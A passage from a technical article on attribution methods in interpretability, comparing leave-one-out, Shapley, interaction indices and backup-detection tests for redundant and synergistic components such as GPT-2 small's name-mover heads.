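With exact measurements, the minimum therefore identifies the same redundant inputs as leave-one-out, but it has an advantage when data are noisy. The researchers simulated four kinds of data 100 times each and measured how consistently each method selected the same inputs across runs. On a scale where 1 means identical selections, the minimum over 50 sampled orders scored 0.98, 0.78, 0.91 and 0.98, while a leave-one-out method scored 0.71, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.67. This advantage probably matters less for a trained network, where a researcher can run the intact and ablated models on the same prompts without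 refitting anything.

For two exact duplicates, each minimum is 0, because each adds nothing once the other is present. Both zeros are correct, but one copy must stay, and someone who deletes every component with a score of zero will delete both and lose the function. Zheng and Raskutti exclude this case by assuming that only one smallest set of inputs preserves full performance. With duplicates, there are two such sets, one for each copy.

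The AND pair causes a different error. Each member adds 0 to the empty set and 1 to its partner, which violates null monotonicity. The minimum is 0 for both members, even though removing either destroys the performance. Since the minimum is ½ for the additive pair and 0 for the other two pairs, it identifies the additive pair but does not distinguish substitutes from components that need each other.

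Zheng and Raskutti suggest that the method could also apply to attention heads and circuits, where they expect null monotonicity to hold if the parts work fairly independently. They warn that strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions or reconfiguration under ablation may break it. Exact duplicates alone do not break it, because once one copy is active, another adds nothing to any larger set. But a backup can break it if a third component blocks the primary one. If B is a backup for P, and C blocks P, then B adds nothing to {P} but may add a lot to {P, C}.

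The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is another reason for caution. An S-inhibition head influences where the name movers attend, so it may add little to a set without name movers and much more to a set with them. The negative name movers also make some contributions negative, and a head's minimum contribution may then show which set it harms most, not whether it has a substitute.

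### Reading the two scores together

If leave-one-out misses the importance of duplicates and the Shapley value misses their redundancy, one could report both. For a pair of components, this works. Let I be their interaction:

I = v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅)

A's Shapley value is the average of its first-in and leave-one-out scores. Subtracting the leave-one-out score, with v(∅) = 0, gives

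φ(A) − LOO(A) = ½ × [v({A}) + v({B}) − v({A, B})] = −I/2

The gap is the same for B. It is 0 for the additive pair, +½ for the OR pair and −½ for the AND pair, so the two scores together distinguish all three pairs. A primary component and its backup both have a gap of b/2, which shows how much of the performance the backup could restore.

Suppression can also produce a positive gap. In the two-player games between the three name movers and a single later head, based on the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the gap is half the rise in the head's contribution when the name movers are gone. The gap is largest, at 0.76, for the negative name mover 10.7, which opposes the name movers in the intact network. It is 0.30 for head 11.2 and 0.13 for the backup head 10.2.

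Extra copies shrink the gap between a component's Shapley value and its leave-one-out score, just as they shrink the Shapley value itself, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how many substitutes exist. The ratio of the two scores is more informative here, because the leave-one-out score is zero however many copies there are.

Averaging over prompts can remove the gap. Suppose two heads form an OR pair on half of the prompts and an AND pair on the other half. Each head alone succeeds on half of the prompts, and the two together succeed on all of them. The additive pair has the same averages, so no score calculated from them can detect either relation. Scoring each prompt separately would reveal both.

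With three components, substitution and cooperation can cancel even on a single prompt. Let performance be the sum of two functions, each worth 1. The first needs either A or B, and the second needs both A and C.

| Set that A joins | Gain on "A or B" | Gain on "A and C" | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {B} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {C} | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {B, C} | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A's leave-one-out score is 1, from the last row. Its Shapley value is also 1, with ½ from each function. The gap between the two scores is zero, although B can completely replace A in the first function. Adding more scores of the same kind does not reveal the redundancy. At removal rate t, A's expected contribution is t from the first function and 1 − t from the second, which sums to 1 at every rate. The first-in score and the Banzhaf value are therefore also 1, the same as for a component that works alone.

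Trained networks contain both redundancy and synergy. *Gotta Catch them all* finds both in a single model. Three heads in layers 22 and 26 work together to produce one form of sycophancy, and the three heads that back one another up are in layers 18 and 22. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured pairs among ten heads of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Redundancy was strongest between head 5.5, which detects repeated sequences, and head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens. Synergy dominated in a pair from the earliest part of the circuit. The paper concludes that one number per head is not enough.

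Neither result shows the two effects cancelling for the same head, but this could plausibly happen for the name movers. Other name movers can partly replace each one, and each also depends on the S-inhibition heads to direct its attention.

In the three-component game, a reader can still see a warning in the scores of B and C, because their gaps are +½ and −½. With four components, even that warning can disappear. Suppose performance is the sum of four functions, each worth 1, that require "A or B", "B and C", "C or D" and "D and A". Every component belongs to one OR and one AND, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1, a Shapley value of 1 and a gap of zero. Four independent components would have the same scores if each contributed 1, and removing any two of them would lower performance by 2. Here, removing A and B lowers it by 3, while removing B and C lowers it by only 1.

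## Scores that report redundancy separately

Scores for connections or pairs of components can separate the OR and AND relations that cancelled out in the last example. Other methods give each component several numbers, or retest it after removing the component it might replace.

### Testing connections from both ends

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. They describe three ways edges into the same component can combine. An AND gate needs every edge, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each edge makes its own contribution.

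As in the patching tests described earlier, noising (disrupting one edge in a normal run) detects AND edges but misses OR edges. Denoising (restoring one edge in a corrupted run) detects OR edges but misses AND edges. Both tests detect ADDER edges.

Most circuit-finding methods use only noising, and their search procedure determines how much of an OR gate they find. ACDC tests edges one at a time and permanently removes those that make little difference. Once it has removed one of two OR edges, the other becomes essential, so it keeps one, and the search order determines which. EdgePruning, which learns an on/off mask under a limit on the number of edges, also keeps one. EAP estimates each edge's effect with all the others intact, so it finds neither.

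Chen and colleagues reproduced these results in a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if x is the sum of the two outputs, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate and ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate. With denoising, all three methods found the whole OR gate but missed one or both edges of the AND gate.

To sort the edges of a real model, the method runs a search once with noising and once with denoising. An edge found only with noising counts as AND, one found only with denoising counts as OR, and one found with both counts as ADDER. Running both searches takes roughly twice the compute of one, whereas the compute needed to test every combination of edges grows exponentially with the number of edges.

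On the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, the effects of removing edges matched their labels. Removing one OR edge barely changed the output, and removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. The edges of an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same role, such as several S-inhibition heads feeding one backup name mover, while the edges of an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles. The three name movers' edges to the output were ADDER edges, which makes sense for heads that add to the same residual stream.

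Working with edges also resolves the three-component example, in which A takes part in both "A or B" and "A and C". If different parts of the network carry out the two functions, A has a separate edge to each, and the tests label one edge OR and the other AND.

Chen and colleagues also built a single search that adds each edge's noising and denoising effects. For two isolated components, this sum is twice the Shapley value. It equals 1 for an edge in an OR pair (0 + 1), an AND pair (1 + 0) or an additive pair (½ + ½), so the search can find all three kinds of edge, but the sum does not distinguish them.

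Removing the circuits found by the combined search did more damage than removing noising circuits of the same size. Repeated searches also agreed more closely. On the name task, the average difference between two 1,000-edge EdgePruning circuits shrank by about 90 edges. But the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well on their own, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes the practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

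The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit has many more edges than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits the same size. A cut-off still handles partial backups awkwardly. If a backup restores half of the performance, the primary scores ½ under noising and 1 under denoising, while the backup scores 0 and ½. A cut-off of 0.2 then labels the primary ADDER and the backup OR, although an OR gate needs at least two edges.

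Both tests miss some gates. Suppose a component works when any two of its three inputs are intact. Removing one input from the intact network leaves two, which is enough, and restoring one input to the corrupted network gives the component only one of the two it needs. Every edge scores zero on both tests, although losing any two inputs destroys the function.

### Interaction scores for pairs

Another approach scores pairs of components directly. It uses the interaction defined earlier, but with any set T of other components active:

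Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {A, B}) − v(T ∪ {A}) − v(T ∪ {B}) + v(T)

The pair score is −1 for the OR pair, +1 for the AND pair and 0 for the additive pair. In the four-component example, it is −1 for AB and CD, +1 for BC and DA, and 0 for AC and BD. The pair scores therefore distinguish redundant pairs from the others, which the single scores did not.

The interaction generally changes with T, so an index has to average it over many sets. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, compare several such indices and introduce their own. Three of these indices give Δ(T) the weights below, where n is the number of components and s is the number of members in T. The formulas for Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap apply when the index scores only single components and pairs.

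| Index | Weight of each set T | Emphasis across removal rates t |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | s!(n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)! | Equal at every rate |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2 × s!(n − s − 1)! / n! | 2t, highest when the network is nearly empty |
| Faith-Shap | 6 × (s + 1)!(n − s − 1)! / (n + 1)! | 6t(1 − t), highest when half is missing |

The indices also treat single components differently. The Shapley interaction index gives them their ordinary Shapley values, so an OR pair scores ½ for each component and −1 for the interaction. These add up to 0, although the pair's performance is 1. Shapley–Taylor gives each single component its first-in score. Faith-Shap fits all the scores at once so that those within each coalition add up as closely as possible to its value, and exactly for the empty and full sets. For an isolated OR pair, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both give 1 for each component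 and −1 for the interaction, which add up to 1. For an AND pair, both give 0 for each component and 1 for the interaction.

The choice of index can change even the sign of a pair's score. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because its members may not cooperate. For any pair, Shapley–Taylor gives +0.1, the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. Shapley–Taylor gives the most weight to the case where nobody else is present and the two people need each other. With everyone else present, the pair's interaction is −0.1, which is the relevant number for predicting what happens if two people leave the full team.

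Extra copies dilute pair scores just as they dilute Shapley values. If m exact duplicates perform a function worth V, two of them interact only when the other m − 2 are missing. Averaging over the removal rates above gives −V/(m − 1) for the Shapley interaction index, −2V/m for Shapley–Taylor and −6V/(m(m + 1)) for Faith-Shap. With eleven duplicates, these are about −0.10V, −0.18V and −0.05V. In the intact network, the interaction is zero for three or more duplicates, because removing both members of the pair still leaves another copy.

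Opposite interactions can also cancel within a pair score. In the gate that needs any two of its three inputs, A and B have an interaction of +1 when C is missing and −1 when C is present. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both average these to 0, the same score they give an independent pair.

These scores also take considerable compute. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so measuring every pair in one state of the network takes more than 10,000 joint ablations. An index must also measure each pair in enough other states to get a good average.

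### A function that needs three components

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* proves that pair scores fail on a three-way XOR, a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is ½ until all three inputs are known, when it becomes 0 or 1. Therefore, only the set of all three has a joint dividend, which is +½ or −½.

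According to the theorem, one family of indices, which includes Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, scores every pair zero. Another family, which includes the Shapley interaction index, spreads the triple's effect over the pairs and gives each +¼ or −¼. Each input is useless without the other two, but a reader could mistake the zero for a sign of independence and −¼ for a sign of redundancy.

The pair scores are zero only when the index also scores triples, in which case the triple receives the missing ½. If Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap score only singles and pairs, the formulas above give pair scores of ±1/6 and ±¼ instead. A complete list of scores up to order three therefore includes the interaction, but reporting only the pair scores from that list omits it.

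The misleading minus sign has a separate cause. The theorem uses the model's output as the coalition value, so the sign depends on whether the correct output is 1 or 0. If the value is instead the reduction in squared error, the triple's dividend is always +½ and the Shapley interaction index gives each pair +¼. That correctly indicates that the inputs complement each other, but it doesn't show that all three are required at once. The paper presents the theorem as an exact failure on one small function rather than an impossibility result for all models.

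### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

The same paper proposes giving each component three numbers instead of one. For component i, list its marginal contributions to every possible set of the others. Let min be the smallest, max the largest and π the first-in score. Then

unique part U = min

redundant part R = π − min

synergistic part S = max − π

The three parts add up to the component's largest contribution. R is positive when a component has a substitute, because it contributes less as others join. S is positive when a component needs a partner, because it contributes more as others join.

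| Component | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either member of the additive pair | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Either member of the OR pair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either member of the AND pair | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A primary whose backup restores b | 1 − b | b | 0 |
| The backup | 0 | b | 0 |
| A in "A or B" plus "A and C" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each input of the three-way XOR | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Each input of the "any two of three" gate | 0 | 0 | 1 |

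The split distinguishes all three pairs, and it shows both of A's relations in the example where they cancelled. Adding copies does not shrink the redundant part, which is still V for each of eleven duplicates worth V. The split fails in the last row, where any one input of the gate is dispensable in the intact network, but R is zero because a single input achieves nothing alone.

Suppression also counts as redundancy. In the earlier example, head Y only cancels head X. X contributes 1 alone and 0 alongside Y, so its redundant part is 1, even though Y cannot replace X. Y contributes 0 alone and −1 alongside X, so its redundant part is also 1.

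The researchers applied the split to ten heads of GPT-2 small on the name task. They measured all 1,024 coalitions on 30 prompts and repeated this with five samples of prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. A coalition is the set of heads left unchanged, while the rest of the ten get their average outputs. Defining a coalition as the ablated heads instead would reverse the sign of the interaction and so swap redundancy with synergy.

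| Head | Role | First-in (π) | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | Detects repeated sequences | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Detects repeated tokens | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |

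Heads 9.9 and 10.0 slightly harm performance when restored alone but help when certain other heads are restored too. This fits their dependence on the S-inhibition heads. The paper equates π with the ordinary patching score and concludes that patching overlooks such heads. But under the paper's definition of a coalition, π measures the effect of restoring one head while the other nine are ablated. The result therefore shows that restoring heads one at a time would overlook such heads, but not whether ablating them one at a time would.

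Head 9.6 has by far the largest redundant part of the ten. Adding it to at least one coalition lowers the logit difference by 1.214. The paper attributes this to the head being a backup, but Wang and colleagues classified 9.6 as a primary name mover.

For each pair, the paper reports the largest positive interaction found in any coalition as synergy and the most negative one as redundancy, so a pair can have both. The researchers averaged these scores over pairs with the same combination of roles, and later repeated the analysis with 26 heads.

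| Pairs of heads | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Repeated-sequence head and S-inhibition head | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Repeated-token head and repeated-sequence head | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

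The paper describes pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but in its ten-head run, synergy exceeds redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads. In the 26-head run, redundancy is slightly higher than synergy for both groups. Whether two name movers appear redundant or synergistic therefore depends on which other heads are in the game. The synergy between repeated-sequence heads and S-inhibition heads is clear in both runs, so it is a more dependable result.

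The negative name movers have the largest redundant parts in the 26-head run, at 3.07 for head 10.7 and 2.70 for head 11.10. Both help when restored alone but do great harm in some other coalitions. Their scores show how strongly their effects depend on which other heads are restored, but don't show that another head could replace them.

Enumerating every coalition of 26 heads would mean evaluating more than 67 million coalitions, so larger games require sampling. A sample may miss the states in which a component contributes least or most. Apart from measurement noise, missing them makes U too high and R and S too low.

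Redundancy is also the role that the method recovers worst when the true roles are known. The researchers trained small networks on synthetic data with one redundant pair of inputs, one unique input, a synergistic pair and a synergistic triple. The correlation between estimated and true roles was 0.978 for uniqueness and 0.846 for synergy, but only 0.185 for redundancy, with large differences between runs. This may be because the true roles describe the data, while the method measures the network. A network that receives the same information twice may use only one copy or add half of each, and in either case neither copy acts as a backup for the other within the network.

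### Testing heads again after removing the primaries

A researcher who already suspects which heads are primary can look for their backups without sampling many coalitions. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablate a chosen primary set and rank every other head by how much its own ablation effect grows. They call the method CoAx:

CoAx score of head u = E(effect of ablating u once the primaries are gone) − E(effect of ablating u in the intact model)

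The effect is the change in the logits of the whole vocabulary. Its size, E, is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts. Calculating E does not require a correct answer for each prompt.

For a simple pair, we can use the squared change in performance in place of E. If A is the primary, B scores 1² − 0² = +1 in the OR pair, 0² − 1² = −1 in the AND pair, and ¼ − ¼ = 0 in the additive pair. A backup that restores a fraction b of the lost performance scores b².

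Squaring also helps distinguish a backup from a suppressor that only suppresses less after an ablation. In the earlier two-player measurements on GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers increased the effect of backup head 10.2 and reduced the effect of negative name mover 10.7. A score computed on the logit difference alone would therefore be positive for 10.2 and negative for 10.7. It would also be negative for backup head 11.2, because that head helped less after the ablation than it had harmed before.

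Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to find without such a test. In their example, the model's logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q)a] × w

Here w is the signal for the right answer, q is 1 if the primaries are present and 0 if they are gone, and a is the backup's activation, which is normally 1. When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever a is, so the backup's ablation effect and gradient are zero. An irrelevant head with the same activation gives the same measurements. When q = 0, the bracket equals a, so ablating the backup removes the whole signal.

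The proof covers only scores that use a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. Other measurements can reveal real backups without ablation. Attention from the last token to the right name identified the documented backup name movers almost perfectly. How closely a head's output rose and fell with those of the primaries also identified them, but less precisely.

### What the test found in GPT-2 small

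The researchers zero-ablated the three primary name movers and examined how the direct contributions to the logit difference moved.

| Source | Intact model | Primaries ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues describe this as a hand-off to the backups, whose contribution almost tripled. But the combined contribution of the other heads changed by slightly more. Together, those heads lowered the logit difference in the intact model, so much of their change may be weaker suppression of the right answer, which earlier experiments also found in this circuit.

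The researchers judged the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Ranking | AUC for the documented backups |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP*, the best gradient-based estimate from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the primaries | 0.758 |
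| Co-activation with the primaries | 0.93 |
| AtP* after removing the primaries, minus AtP* before | 0.938 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since the same comparison works nearly as well with AtP*. But the eight heads CoAx ranks highest include only four of the eight documented backups.

The documented labels also favor methods of this kind, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups partly by their effects after the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads, using attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. On this set, CoAx scored 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Co-activation again did well, at 0.955.

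The ranking depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random groups of three, the researchers selected 16 that resembled the true primaries in depth, damage and overall change in output. Removing these groups gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so a large disturbance alone doesn't reveal the backups. Adding four unrelated heads to the three correct primaries also weakened the ranking, lowering the AUC to 0.74.

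Removing only one of the three primaries still gave an AUC of 0.94, which would not happen with exact duplicates. If A, B and C are duplicates and a researcher removes only A, ablating B does nothing because C remains, so B's CoAx score is zero. A copy gets a nonzero score only when the primary set contains all the other copies. The real backups evidently respond even when some primaries remain.

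A head's high rank does not prove that it takes part in the repair, so the researchers ran a freezing test. They ablated the primaries while holding selected heads at their intact outputs, which kept those heads from compensating. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing CoAx's top eight lowered it by 0.90. Freezing a random eight lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation. But the drop was larger for the top eight by co-activation (1.97) and by AtP* (1.36). The test confirms that CoAx's heads matter for the repair, but not that CoAx is the best way to select them.

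A stricter test removed the primaries along with either CoAx's top eight heads or the documented backups, then compared the resulting logit differences. They were 0.99 apart on average, which Gong and colleagues call a close match. However, random heads gave a gap of 1.24, and the intact model's logit difference is only 2.57.

### Cost and results on other models

CoAx needs two ablation runs per candidate and two shared runs, one with the intact model and one without the primaries. For the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small, it evaluates the prompt set 284 times. In a test with 48 prompts on a single GPU, it took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

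The score's two measurements differ by the sum of all interactions between the candidate and the primary set, including those that involve several primary heads at once. Measuring only this sum keeps computation low, but it doesn't show which primary head a backup replaces, and positive and negative interactions can cancel.

Gong and colleagues also compared CoAx scores with the repair that each head carried in freezing tests, using four primary sets and three prompt forms for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. CoAx scores therefore provide some information about repair outside the documented backups, but too little to predict it well for individual heads.

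The researchers tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. They removed the four strongest heads together with ten more selected by each method. In every model, removing CoAx's ten did more additional damage than removing ten random heads. Averaged over model families, the additional damage was 6.70 times the random figure for CoAx and 6.86 times for AtP*, which scores heads without removing the primaries. CoAx did better than AtP* in five of the eight models. This test does not isolate backups, because heads that already mattered in the intact model also add to the damage. Only GPT-2 small has documented backups for a direct comparison.

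### Treating substitutes as one player

Once a researcher has found likely substitutes, the simplest way to measure their shared importance is to switch them on and off together, so that the group counts as one player. Each member of an OR pair scores 0 under leave-one-out, but the pair scores 1 as a group. In the earlier example of dilution, the group of eleven duplicates would rank above the single component, and would do so with any number of copies.

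An AND pair also scores 1 as a group, so the group score alone does not show redundancy. Comparing it with the sum of the members' separate leave-one-out scores does, because that sum is 0 for the OR pair, 1 for the additive pair and 2 for the AND pair.

The ablations by Gong and colleagues allow this calculation for the name movers. Ablating the eleven primary and backup heads one at a time lowered the logit difference by a total of 0.67, while ablating them all at once lowered it by 1.30. The primaries and the backups can also be treated as two players. Each group's Shapley value is then the average of its effect with the other group present and its effect with the other group ablated.

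| Group | Effect with the other group active | Effect with the other group ablated | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary name movers | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.30 | 1.02 | 0.66 |

The two groups get almost equal credit, although the primaries directly contributed more than four times as much as the backups in the intact model. Grouping removes the dilution of credit among heads within each group, but the Shapley value still includes what the backups would contribute if the primaries were absent.

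Grouping components also makes exact calculation practical, since the seven groups in the name-completion circuit have only 128 coalitions, but the scores no longer distinguish between members of a group.

The Owen value scores groups and their members when the groups are known in advance. It averages a component's marginal contribution over only the orders in which each group's members join one after another. Each group's total is the Shapley value it would have if every group were a single player. The members of an OR pair and an AND pair still get ½ each, so the Owen value doesn't show whether a group's members are redundant or both needed.

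Incomplete groups distort the result. If A, B and C are exact duplicates, each has a Shapley value of ⅓. If a researcher groups only A and B, the game becomes one with two duplicate players, so C's score rises to ½ and the Owen value gives A and B ¼ each. C gains credit only because the researcher overlooked its similarity to the others. Under the Banzhaf value, by contrast, merging two players gives the new player the sum of their old scores. In this example, A, B and C each score ¼ before the merger, and afterwards the merged player and C each score ½.

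Grouping heads by role is a reasonable starting point, since Chen and colleagues found that most OR gates combine heads with the same role. But heads 3.0 and 5.5, the most redundant pair in the ten-head experiment, have different roles, so grouping by role alone would have put them in different groups and split their shared credit.

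## How the rankings differ on trained networks

Suppose four duplicate components perform a function worth 10 units of performance, and a fifth component with no substitute performs another function worth 1. The leave-one-out score is 0 for each duplicate and 1 for the unique component, so the unique component ranks first. Its Shapley value is also 1, but each duplicate's is 10/4 = 2.5, so all four duplicates rank above it. With eleven duplicates instead of four, each one's Shapley value falls to 10/11 ≈ 0.91, and the unique component ranks first under both scores.

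Under the Shapley value, duplicates that share a function worth V outrank a unique component worth u only if there are fewer than V/u of them. In this example, the two rankings disagree when there are two to nine duplicates and agree when there is only one copy or more than ten. A network can therefore contain duplicates even when the rankings match.

### Shapley rankings of filters, heads and experts

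Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Each filter responds to one visual pattern wherever it occurs in an image. The researchers removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, without changing any weights. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference.

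The result shows that no other filters could adequately replace the top twenty. It doesn't show how the twenty relate to each other, because removing both members of a pair does the same damage whether the pair is OR, AND or additive. The comparison with random filters also doesn't show that the Shapley value was necessary, because a leave-one-out ranking could find many of the same filters if the top ones have no substitutes.

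Held and Yang instead set out to find heads that do harm. They fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-R on English examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then scored its 144 heads separately for each of 15 languages, using accuracy on 512 examples as the coalition value, and removed every head whose score was reliably below zero, which was between four and nine heads per language. This raised accuracy by 1.59 percentage points on average, while removing the same number of heads at random lowered it in nearly every language. In a second task, labelling parts of speech, removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%.

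Removing only heads with negative scores doesn't remove exact duplicates, since their Shapley values are positive and their leave-one-out scores are zero. The choice of score matters more when other heads respond to an ablation. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing every head with a negative patching score would remove name mover 9.6.

Held and Yang also used their scores to remove heads one by one, continuing well after the harmful ones were gone. Averaged over all levels of pruning, this kept accuracy 5.8 points higher than random pruning but only 0.6 points higher than pruning by a gradient-based score. The largest advantage over the gradient score was 12.2 points, when 44% of the model was left. The gradient score did better once more than 80% of the heads were gone, but by then neither pruned model did much better than guessing. The Shapley scores also took about 100 times as much computing.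 Held and Yang did not include single ablation as a baseline, so these results don't show how a leave-one-out ranking would have performed.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the same method to grammar. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each, to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, and scored the heads separately on 67 grammatical constructions. Constructions with similar head scores formed clusters that often matched categories in linguistic theory. To test the clusters, they ablated the ten highest-scoring heads for one construction and measured how much worse the models did on the others.

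Removing more of the top heads lowered average accuracy almost linearly. A group of exact duplicates would cause no loss until the last copy was removed, and then a sudden drop. But a linear average doesn't rule out duplicates, because sudden drops at different points for different constructions can average out to a straight line.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) scored the largest components, which are subnetworks called experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. The model has eight experts in each of its 32 layers, and each layer uses two of them for each token. The researchers scored all 256 on arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. The calculation took almost nine days on one GPU.

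One expert in the first layer scored far above the others in all three areas. Removing it alone lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, so leave-one-out and the Shapley value both give it high importance. Removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. This shows only that the seven are dispensable while the eighth is present, though Dixit and colleagues take it as a sign of redundancy. The seven are not full substitutes for the eighth, because together they could not make up for its loss.

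The researchers then removed experts according to their arithmetic scores and tested the model on school mathematics problems, of which it normally solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single top expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The 70 experts may back each other up, or most of them may contribute little to solving these problems. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping functions cannot be detected from individual contributions alone, and suggest measuring interactions between pairs.

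A related pattern appears in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In a network trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 highest-scoring of 200 neurons reduced accuracy to chance. A network trained without the penalty still had 50% accuracy after its top 40 were removed. The second network relied on more neurons, but the scores don't show whether those neurons duplicated each other or each did a small part of the work.

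None of these four studies scored GPT-2 small, so they don't rank its backup name movers.

### Sampling orders and stopping early

All four studies estimated their scores by permutation sampling, which averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each order, the researcher starts with the intact network and switches the components off one at a time, which gives one measurement per component.

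Duplicates make this estimate noisier. In each order, the last of m duplicates to be removed scores V and the others score 0, so each duplicate scores V in 1/m of all orders. After K sampled orders, the typical error is √((m − 1)/K) of the true value. With the 1,000 orders that Dixit and colleagues used, this is about 3% for a pair of duplicates and 10% for eleven.

Following each removal order to the end takes many evaluations, so researchers often stop early. Ghorbani and Zou stop when performance falls below a threshold at which they consider the network dead. Held and Yang stop when fewer than half the heads remain, regardless of performance, and Fekete and Bjerva do the same.

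Stopping at half limits the measurements to removal rates between 0 and ½. At removal rate t, a duplicate's expected contribution is V · t^(m−1). In a network with many components, its average over the sampled range is

2 × (integral of V · t^(m−1) from 0 to ½) = (V/m) × 2^(1−m)

The integral is doubled because its range has length one half. Each duplicate's true Shapley value is V/m, so it gets a fraction 2^(1−m) of that value. A unique component (m = 1) gets all of it, while each member of a pair (m = 2) gets V/4 instead of V/2.

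| Copies of a function worth 10 | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Shapley, stopping at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.0009 |

With this shortcut, each copy ranks below the unique component worth 1 once there are three duplicates, whereas under the true Shapley value there can be up to nine before this happens. The shortcut therefore ranks the components in the opening example, which has four duplicates, the same way leave-one-out does.

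The researcher can leave the skipped steps out of the average, as in the table, or record them as zero. Every component falls in the skipped half equally often, so recording zeros halves every score. A unique component gets V/2 and each member of a pair gets V/8. The ranking stays the same, and with either method the scores don't add up to the network's total performance. Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm records zeros. Held and Yang explain when they stop but not how they count the skipped steps. That choice affects the size of their scores but should not affect the order.

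Recording zeros for skipped contributions distorts credit less when the stopping point is a performance threshold than when it is a fixed number of heads. In any order, the skipped contributions add up to the performance at the stopping point minus the performance with everything off. If that difference is small and no component hurts performance, no component can lose much credit. But a network with half its heads off may still perform well, so stopping there can skip a large part of the credit.

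The half rule can also make a nearly neutral head look harmful. Head 11.2 of GPT-2 small has a Shapley value of −0.06 in the two-player game with the name movers, but its average over removal rates up to one half is −0.21.

Held and Yang's faster method, which includes the half rule, produced prunings that were on average 1.6 points better than those from plain permutation sampling. The comparison cannot show whether stopping early was the reason, because the faster method also stopped sampling any head that was clearly not harmful and used the saved computation on the others.

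### Ablating many heads at once

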